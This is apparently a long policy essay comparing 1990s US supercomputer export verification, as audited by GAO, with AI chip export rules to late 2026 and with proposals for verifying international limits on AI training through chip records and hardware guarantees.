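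Inspectors also depended on exporters' records to know where to go, and GAO found in 1998 that these were sometimes poor. One company sold through several dealers but reported only one. Another supplied end-use statements from its dealers instead of the final users, and listed the end use as "resale" for several foreign sales. An official following up a sale by either company might have been able to trace the computer only as far as a dealer. A third company did better by requiring its dealers, by contract, to identify the final user and obtain a statement from it.

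### China's refusal and the arrangement of June 1998

Several governments objected to American officials inspecting equipment on their territory. Britain, Germany and France did not allow it, but they did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. That was an acceptable substitute among allies with similar export controls, but it would have been much less reliable in a country whose government was the suspected user.

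China had refused American requests for inspections since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. While preparing their 1998 review, GAO's auditors asked to see three computer sites in Beijing, and the Chinese government refused them one. Russia wanted more notice for one site than the auditors' schedule allowed.

In June 1998, the month of President Clinton's summit in Beijing, Commerce and the Chinese trade ministry reached an arrangement that allowed some visits. It was not legally binding, and it did little for the first year's figures. GAO explained why officials had not checked 190 of the 191 computers:

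- Companies had shipped 105 of them after the 1997 law took effect but before the arrangement did, and China would not let Americans see those machines.
- Another 82 went to China after June 1998 but fell outside the arrangement. Commerce could seek a visit only if the Chinese government had issued an end-user certificate for the computer. Exporters had sold these 82 without a licence, and at the time nothing obliged them to obtain a certificate for such a sale.
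- Requests for the last three were pending at the embassy.

The arrangement left out unlicensed sales, which made up most of the trade with China. Commerce closed this gap in January 1999 by requiring a Chinese certificate for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, licensed or not. The rule applied only to shipments after 11 February 1999, so it did not cover the 187 computers in the first two groups. In written testimony more than a year later, Johnson (2000) said Commerce had still not visited any computer shipped to China before the arrangement and believed it would be futile to try.

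The administration kept the text secret, saying that China objected to its release. The Cox committee, which had read it, reported that China regarded American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries conduct any check, and would allow no checks more than six months after a computer arrived. If the committee described the time limit correctly, it was a serious weakness, because a buyer could keep to the approved work for six months and then switch to other uses without facing a check.

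At the May 2000 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Senator Thompson said the Cox committee had judged the arrangement "wholly inadequate" and asked why the public could not read it. Harold Johnson of GAO had not read it and knew of no national security reason to keep it from the public.

### The odds of catching a diverted computer

The first year's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a cheating buyer had to fear. Suppose that buyers diverted three of the 390 computers, that officials chose which machines to visit at random, and that a visit always exposed a diverted machine. Officials visited 104 computers and left 286 alone. The probability that all three diverted machines were among the 286 is

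286/390 × 285/389 × 284/388 ≈ 0.39

The chance of catching at least one of the three was about 61%. If all three were in China, where officials visited one of 191 computers, the chance was 3/191, or about 1.6%.

These figures assume that inspections always detect diversion. That is reasonable if the computer has been moved, because the official will find it missing. It is much too optimistic for diversion-in-place, where the computer stays where it is but is used for different work. The last column of the table instead assumes that a visit to a diverted computer has a one-in-ten chance of detecting the diversion, a rate invented for this table because nobody has measured the real one.

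| Location of the three diverted computers | Chance of catching at least one if a visit always exposes diversion | Chance if a visit exposes it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Tier 3 | 61% | 8% |
| Tier 3 outside China | 89% | 15% |
| China | 1.6% | 0.16% |

Outside China, a company that resold its computer took a substantial risk, particularly if it wanted to buy American equipment again. The risk in China was almost zero. Buyers there would have had to divert 96 of the 191 computers for a single random visit to have an even chance of finding a diverted one.

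The table is based on random visits. Agents who concentrated on suspicious buyers would have done better than it shows, but agents in China, where the government could decline a request for a visit, might have done worse.

### Why location was easier to check than use

In 1998, US officials agreed with GAO that on-site checks, as traditionally conducted, established only that a computer was physically present. Specialists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. The officials who made the visits could not determine this, partly because they had received no training specific to computers.

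A user could have hidden forbidden work by giving a weapons program an innocent name, running it overnight, and deleting it before the inspectors arrived. Even if inspectors found the program, they might have learned little from it without the data it had run on.

The laboratory specialists thought an inspector could tell what a computer was used for by reviewing its internal data, but they said this would be costly and intrusive and would need sophisticated analysis by experts. The inspector would have to read programs, input files and records of past jobs, and judge whether they fitted the work the owner claimed to do. This would expose an oil company's survey data or a bank's customer accounts to foreign officials.

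As a hypothetical example, if two specialists needed two weeks to check each computer, the first year's 390 machines would have taken 1,560 person-weeks, or about 34 people working full time for a year. The people best able to recognise nuclear weapons calculations worked at the American weapons laboratories, where they had other work to do.

Johnson told the Senate committee that he thought Commerce had sometimes sent laboratory technicians to examine computers. When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether the law allowed such inspections, Johnson said he believed it did but would have to check. He added that getting the buyer and its government to cooperate was a separate question.

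Engineers had been working on ways to make the computer itself easier to audit. The Cox committee listed four that were in advanced development in 1994:

- a version of the Unix operating system that would run only approved programs
- a sealed recorder, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, that would keep a long-term record of the machine's activity
- system software that would stop working unless the manufacturer renewed it at fixed times
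- programs that would search very large activity logs for the few entries worth a specialist's attention

An inspector could have used a recorder that the owner could not alter to learn something about the computer's use in the months before a visit, as well as on the day. The search programs, which the committee thought showed the most promise, would have saved the specialists time. None of these devices had yet proved to be at once cheap, sensitive enough to detect most illegal activity, and hard for a determined owner to defeat.

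Johnson still considered ordinary visits worthwhile because an official could see what kind of establishment had the computer, and because the prospect of a visit helped to "keep the system honest". His argument is reasonable if the aim is to deter resale, but much weaker if the owner keeps the computer and uses it for different work.

### Commerce's complaint about resources

Commerce objected to having to visit every computer. In its comments on the 1999 review, the department said it had taken enforcement staff away from investigations and other preventive work to make the visits. It also predicted that checking every machine would soon be impossible, because computers were becoming faster and cheaper and more of them would exceed 2,000 MTOPS.

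When GAO asked for evidence, Commerce could not name any check on other goods that it had failed to make because its staff were busy with computers, and it had no analysis of when the computer checks would become impossible. GAO accepted that the new licensing limits would free many of the computers already in China from any future licence requirement, but the 1997 law still required the visits.

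Commerce had the better argument about where the visit requirement was heading. The administration raised the licensing limits for Tier 3 countries in July 1999, but the threshold for compulsory visits stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. Once the new limits were fully in force, an exporter could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to the Chinese army without a licence, yet agents still had to inspect it. Hoydysh, speaking for the manufacturers, complained to the Senate committee that the visits were another burden their foreign competitors did not face.

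The prediction had not yet come true in the second year. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) reported nearly 700 exports to Tier 3, 473 of them to China, and more than 240 visits. (It put the previous year's visits at 101, slightly below GAO's count.) Visits had more than doubled, while exports rose by 80%. If all the visits were to computers exported that year, officials reached about a third of those computers, and the chance of catching at least one of three diverted machines rose to about 72%.

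Access to China improved too. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Completes 100th End-Use Check in China* (2000), American officials had made 100 checks there by October 2000, most of them on high-performance computers. China had received 664 such computers in the first two reporting years alone, so the checks could have covered at most about 15% of them. That would be far better than one in 191, but well below the share checked in Russia and India in the first year.

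### Checks from 2000 to 2002

In January 2004 GAO published a broader review of all dual-use goods, from computers to thermal cameras and chemicals. It covered 14 countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for these countries and completed 428 checks, or about one for every 18 licences. Officials rated 82% of the checks favourable.

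By then a favourable rating no longer meant that anyone had seen the goods. Agents gave more than one in six of the favourable ratings, 62 in all, without seeing the item. They made 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of at the company using the goods, and still rated 57 of those favourable. In Russia, agents visited an importer of thermal cameras and found that all but one of the cameras were out on demonstration around the country. They accepted the company's assurances and rated the check favourable. In India, where an owner had moved a computer to an office in another city, agents were stricter and recorded that they could not account for the whole shipment.

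Almost every licence for these countries carried conditions, but agents often just asked whether the user was complying, and sometimes did not ask at all. Of 25 companies that GAO visited or spoke to, nine said that American officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify compliance. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Commerce did not require exporters to pass them on in writing, and several Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale, including one that produced its sales contract when the auditors asked to see them.

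The computer's end user had to sign the safeguard plan, so it could not easily claim that it hadn't been told the rules.

GAO also surveyed the agents who had made the visits, and 26 of 35 replied. About two-thirds said it was easy to assess compliance with licence conditions for digital computers, general electrical equipment and machine tools. This seems to contradict the weapons laboratory specialists, who had said that computer use was easy to hide. The two groups most likely had different tasks in mind. An agent can check fairly easily whether a computer is in the right room, and can at least look for a forbidden outside connection. Finding out what the machine calculated last month takes other skills, and most of the agents said they had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security.

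Proper technical help could improve inspections. In February 2003, Commerce assembled a team of engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department to check chip-making equipment in China. The engineers spent a day learning about the tools on the licence and how to judge their use, then examined the equipment and concluded that the company was complying. Chip-making tools are probably easier to judge than computers, because they make a physical product that an engineer can measure, while a finished calculation may leave no trace.

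Access still varied by country. Russia placed no limit on the items Americans could check, although some government bodies wanted advance notice. India denied access to certain facilities and items but opened every site the agents requested in May 2003. China limited the number of checks each year.

The checks seldom had consequences. The Commerce Department put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, but a listed company could still receive a licence. One senior official described an unfavourable check as the opinion of two individuals. Officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a check, but they may have been speaking from memory, because the department's database did not record how a case had started.

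Commerce disputed GAO's conclusion that the checks gave only limited assurance. It argued that GAO had expected too much of the visits and that nobody could judge them apart from its other enforcement work. The argument about other enforcement work has some merit. In the Changsha case, for example, Commerce traced a computer by inquiring through the embassy when China did not allow visits. The claim that GAO expected too much is harder to accept, because Commerce's own guidance of June 2000 had called the checks the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export.

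### The reporting rule today

American exporters must still report shipments of very fast computers to Tier 3 countries. As of July 2026, *High performance computers* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security by the end of the month after the export. The rule covers computers whose adjusted peak performance exceeds the limit in the control list, and parts for enhancing computers already in those countries.

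The report gives the licence number, the date, the carrier and its shipping document, and the end user's name and address. It also lists the equipment's model and serial numbers and its performance in weighted teraflops. For exports to China, the exporter adds the end-user certificate number. The exporter signs to certify that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

An official with this report would know where to go and which serial number to look for, but officials could already locate and identify computers reasonably well. The exporter does not have to state what the computer is for. The section's title refers to verification, but its text does not provide for a visit.

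### Whether the safeguard plans failed

The visits after 1997 covered both licensed and unlicensed computers, and few of the computers had a safeguard plan, so the visits did not specifically test those plans. From January 1996 to September 1997, the five largest Tier 3 buyers received 185 high-performance computers, of which only 20 had an individual licence: 18 in Israel and one each in Russia and Saudi Arabia. The other 165 had no licence conditions, but their owners still had to follow the general export rules.

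For computers that had a safeguard plan, the government had reserved strong inspection powers, including access to usage logs, visits at short notice and remote monitoring. In 1998, Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said that monitoring the plans was ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

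Some exporters took that responsibility seriously. IBM's engineer, for example, read the logs at China's weather agency. But no public source shows how many exporters took it seriously, how often they found breaches, or how many breaches they reported to Commerce.

No safeguard plan covered the computers that went to Changsha and the Russian weapons laboratories, so these best-known violations of the 1990s do not show whether inspectors could detect misuse under a plan. A plan would have failed if a buyer signed it and then used the computer for forbidden work despite the checks. GAO asked the agencies for information about diversions and violations, and its published findings describe no such case.

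The lack of a known breach is weak evidence that the plans worked, because the government had stopped making the checks most likely to find one. Officials appear to have barely tested the plans. They could have started by reading a year of logs from a few licensed computers with help from a laboratory specialist. In 1998, Tier 3 had few enough of those computers to make this practical.

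## Thresholds and end-use conditions in AI chip export rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department again used a performance threshold to control computing power, but applied it to individual chips instead of whole computers. These chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. During training, thousands of them process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restated their purpose of keeping China from using the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance.

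Adjusted peak performance is a poor measure of AI chips because it ignores operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, and AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### How the rules rate an AI chip

The control list uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula doubles it because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, repeats the calculation for each bit length the chip supports, and keeps the highest result.

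Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, can perform about 494.7 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit calculation gives the same TPP.

CTP gave short numbers more credit, so the H200's highest rating would have been for its shortest numbers, at roughly 600 million MTOPS, over 3,000 times the last Tier 3 limit. TPP, unlike CTP, applies to one chip at a time, so a manufacturer could try to escape the limit by dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones for the buyer to link together.

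The October 2023 revision dealt with this through performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. (Silicon made with older types of transistor does not count.) The revision set two categories:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
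| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H200 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the upper category. Spreading the same circuits over more silicon would not help much, because each quarter would need more than 2,470 square millimetres to get its density below 1.6. That is about three times the largest area that chip factories normally print in one piece. Nvidia could get below the thresholds by dividing the design into ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

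Manufacturers designed products around both versions of the rule. The 2022 threshold covered only chips that could also exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips, kept their full processing speed and sold them to China. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just outside both categories. A buyer needed about seven H20s to match the TPP of one H200, and the formula did not limit how many it could order. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway.

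The 2023 revision created a licence exception for some less powerful chips. It works much like the 1997 notice procedure. The exporter notifies Commerce 25 days before shipping to China, and officials decide whether to require a licence.

### The country tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing of advanced AI chip exports to every country through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exceptions to the licence requirement in effect sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect refusal, and the rest could buy limited quantities. Each country in this middle tier was normally limited to a total of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H200s.

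The 1996 tiers limited the speed of each computer but not the number of computers. The 2025 rule counted the total because its drafters expected leading AI developers to need ever larger clusters. The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, since anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips used for it.

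Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, which left exporters unsure for 18 months which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

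### What is in force in December 2026

The current rules combine the chip thresholds with tests of who owns the buyer and who rents the chips. In this table, "China" includes Hong Kong and Macau. The ownership and data-centre rules also cover other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence for advanced AI chips to countries on American lists for arms embargoes, national security or missile proliferation | In force, apart from some close partners |
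| Licence for sales anywhere to a company with a Chinese parent | In force; officials normally refuse |
| Sales of H200-class chips to China | Case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |
| Licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force since 19 November 2026; exempts American-owned buyers if the seller reports |
| Licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies | In force since 19 November 2026; existing services have 90 days to obtain one |
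| Country tiers of January 2025 | Rescinded |
| Required means of locating exported chips | None; a bill is pending |
| Ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China | None by statute; a bill is pending |

The ownership test has caused some confusion. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without one, though administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

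As in 1997, Congress is using the annual defence bill to tighten the controls. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-related measures to the bill. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the measures needed gave it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

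### Conditions on a Chinese buyer of H200s

Until January 2026, officials presumed that they would refuse any application to sell an H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, which neither CTP nor TPP takes into account. The exporter has to certify or supply the following:

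- **Use.** No military, intelligence or weapons user may have the chips or reach them over a network.
- **Remote users.** The exporter lists any intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. It also describes how the buyer screens its customers.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without the bureau's permission. It also may not give a forbidden user access to an algorithm trained on them.
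- **Security.** The exporter describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.
- **Quantity.** The total TPP sold to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for the same chip, and exports may not delay American orders.

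Some of these conditions repeat the safeguard plans of the 1990s, which also named the permitted users and restricted remote access. The condition on trained models is new. The earlier plans did not restrict where an engineer could take the drawings of an aircraft he had designed on a licensed Cray. An AI model's weights are much more valuable to a forbidden user than drawings, because he can keep using them for new work on other chips.

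In other respects the buyer's obligations are lighter than in 1996. The rule does not require usage logs, approval of programs, resident staff from the exporter, or a signature from the Chinese government. The bureau promises to check the exporter's certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but sets no schedule of visits. Resale within China requires a further licence, which officials review with a presumption of denial.

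The quantity limit could still allow China to buy a great deal of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell up to 500,000 to China, ten times the standard limit for a middle-tier country under the abandoned 2025 rule. The bureau expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, so officials would have time to examine each one more closely than they could the hundreds of notices in 1998.

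### Conditions on data centres abroad

For years, American export rules did not stop a company that could not buy chips from renting them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates this position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau took the same view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use a data centre in Malaysia to access chips that Americans could not ship to it. The supercomputer safeguard plans of the 1990s had been stricter about remote users.

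In October 2024 the bureau began approving foreign data centres in advance, under a rule listed in FR Tracker's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. An approved operator could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return it had to satisfy officials about its physical and computer security, report regularly on its chips and customers, and let Americans inspect the site. This was the nearest successor to the 1990s safeguard plan, but operators joined voluntarily to get chips sooner.

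The rule of November 2026 is compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

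According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s. Officials add up the chips' TPP with no discount for linking them, and they count separate sites as one if the operator networks them to share work. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two connected buildings, just as a buyer in the 1990s could not avoid controls by ordering a large computer in instalments.

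The requirement also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and two years later rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then, even if it got the chips from someone else. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know that its customer is running a recommender system, and the same chips can train other models.

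Morrison Foerster said some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the limit and the method of adding up sites may still change.

### Locating and inspecting the chips

No US rule yet requires exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, another of the three measures bound for the defence bill, would have Commerce require a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company declarations, or location signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives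 had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so the requirement might not take effect until late 2027. Commerce could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, objected in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who expects an audit can move incriminating equipment first. The safeguard plans had addressed this problem by providing for visits at short notice, although in 1998 Commerce was not making any.

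When the government announced the November rule, it did not say how many inspectors it had or how many data centres they would visit. It is relying on penalties and on the sellers instead. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found Commerce engaging less with industry. This is awkward because the November rule expects chip sellers, factories and data centres to work out who ultimately owns each customer, a harder version of the task that Sun's reseller failed at in 1996.

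### What is known about smuggling

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. The case is solid evidence that smugglers can handle chips in large batches, but it doesn't show how many chips get through.

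In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from scattered reports and market activity, but they did attempt the measurement that GAO had faulted the Stanford researchers for omitting in 1995.

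Other evidence is weaker. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a licence requirement on five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because it considered diversion there likely enough to justify one, but it can act on suspicion. House Democrats are seeking records on how officials handled an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips and a company called Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Their inquiry concerns the government's conduct and has not established that anyone smuggled chips.

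### Whether the thresholds will erode again

People who expect AI chip thresholds to become outdated, as the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s did, point out that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. In the 1990s, thresholds became outdated mainly because hardware got faster. Now a chip of fixed speed also becomes more useful each year as developers improve the methods they run on it.

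Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H200s, just under the November limit, and gets 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. It would need almost 11 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the 2025 rule began to control a model's weights. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the company could match the result in under two years with the methods of 2027, and in about three and a half months with those of 2028. It could already train older models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model of December 2024, on Nvidia chips with about the same TPP as the H200. That would take five months on 757 chips.

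Whether this counts as failure depends on the limit's purpose. A fixed limit can only delay China in gaining a particular capability, such as help with designing a weapon. It can still keep American developers ahead, because they use the better algorithms too and have far more chips.

Those who think AI chips will stay controllable point first to how few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and it and its main American rivals rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make the most advanced ones. India could build the Param from processors on open sale, but a country refused AI chips today has few other suppliers. American rules also apply to the manufacturers. A manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways that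 designers in restricted countries, or with parent companies there, could overcome the presumption.

China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips, making up for slower chips by using more of them, as Indian, Chinese and Russian designers did in the 1990s. When the bureau asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would fill the gap left by American ones. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. Chinese chips weaken the case for the controls only to the extent that China can make enough of them, and the limits on foreign factories and chip-making equipment are meant to prevent that.

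The other argument for control is that chips training a large model together must exchange a lot of data. In the simplest method, each chip works on its own share of the training data, and all of them then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them once takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit network, but less than half a second over the H200's own links. If a company scattered its chips around many offices, they would sit idle nearly all the time, like the workstations in the weather example.

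The advantage of tightly connected chips over separate groups is shrinking. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, with little or no loss of quality. Running a finished model for many users is more like ray tracing than weather forecasting, because each request is independent. Small groups of smuggled chips could do this well if each group had enough memory to hold the model.

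### The old controllability factors

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues listed six factors that made a computer hard to control. How hard AI hardware is to control depends on whether officials are trying to track individual servers, which typically hold eight chips, or large clusters.

| Factor | Single servers | Clusters of 10,000 chips or more |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fit in a crate | Need a building and megawatts of power |
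| Age | Owners sell them on when newer chips arrive | Operators may sell thousands of used chips at once |
| Room for upgrades | Buyers can add more without the maker's help | Buyers also need more power, cooling and fast links |
| Numbers | Manufacturers ship chips by the million | Few enough for officials to list |
| Sales channels | Server makers, dealers and resellers | Few sellers, but operators can rent to many users |
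| Entry price | Several hundred thousand dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

By these standards, a single AI server is about as hard to control as the Silicon Graphics machines that the researchers gave up on after two years. The H200 had been on sale for just under two years when the government began considering sales to China, although officials justified that decision by citing American technological leadership and did not claim to have lost control of the chip. A large cluster is more like the old Crays because it is expensive, hard to move, and has a limited number of potential buyers.

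Under the researchers' test, a threshold should not be lower than what a restricted buyer could obtain anyway. The low estimate of smuggling in 2024 is 10,000 chips, which would total 13 times the November limit if they were as fast as an H200. The limit would fail the test if one company could gather those chips in one place. But if smugglers delivered them a few servers at a time to hundreds of owners, a Chinese developer still could not easily get 758 connected chips at home. It would then have reason to rent them abroad, and a licence requirement could still delay the developer.

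## Can AI data centres be held to permitted uses?

A safeguard plan let a buyer keep a powerful computer in return for using it only for approved work. Some researchers want governments to make a similar deal with each other over AI chips. Countries would keep their data centres and could still run existing models for users (inference), but would not train large new ones.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. Under their draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any cluster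 more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be at a declared site under continuous inspection.

They chose 16 H100s partly because a violation would take so long. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach 10²⁴. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a banned run would use only 3.9% of them, or about 13% at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all of a large site's chip-hours.

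### The 1996 conditions and their modern counterparts

Most of the ideas for checking such a site resemble something on the Commerce Department's 1996 list.

| 1996 condition | Proposed counterpart | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily usage logs | Records of each job that the operator cannot secretly alter | Components exist, but nobody has shown a complete system at a large site |
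| Certified production programs | Lists of approved code and models, enforced by the hardware | Commercial security features exist, but they do not reliably restrain the chip's owner |
| Statistical job profiles | Classifying work by power draw and network traffic | Successful tests on single chips and small servers, and simulations of whole sites |
| Isolated terminals | Slow links between groups of chips | The equipment is ordinary, but the right limit is unknown |
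| Exporter's staff on site | A cloud provider that runs the chips for the user | Providers already keep billing records and can cut customers off |

### Records and approved programs

The old usage logs were only as reliable as the people who kept them. Modern proposals rely on hashes, short codes calculated from data. Any change to the data changes its hash, so an operator who has handed over the hash cannot later substitute a different record.

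*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this to inference. Its proposed device sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world and records hashes of the traffic. A check could then work like this:

1. The device sends the inspectors a hash of each request and each reply, while the operator keeps the full text.
2. The inspectors choose some requests at random, and the operator supplies the text and the model it says it used.
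3. A separate computer that both sides trust confirms that the text matches the hashes.
4. That computer runs the model on the same request and compares the result with the recorded reply.

If 1% of the records were false and a re-run always exposed a false one, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But re-running recorded jobs cannot reveal a job that the operator never recorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" to address this problem. Inspectors subtract the chip time of verified jobs from the total that the site's chips could have supplied, then check whether the remainder is large enough for a banned run.

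Both steps need a computer that neither government could use to steal the other's models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Re-running a job does not always give exactly the same answer, so inspectors would have to know how much difference to accept.

Lists of approved programs are closer to existing products. Nvidia's H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can prove remotely that its security features are genuine. In principle, inspectors could use such features to confirm that a chip was running an approved program and model. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that these features protect cloud customers who share a machine, but do not protect the chip against an owner who can take it apart. Ansari also found that they did not yet cover work spread over many chips.

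Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor", a security chip that would supervise the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Because rival governments might each suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one device in every 1,000, and 1,000 devices had been compromised, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of the compromised devices.

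Ansari classed this design as needing research, and cited an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A treaty signed in 2027 could not rely on it for some years.

### Recognising training from its power draw

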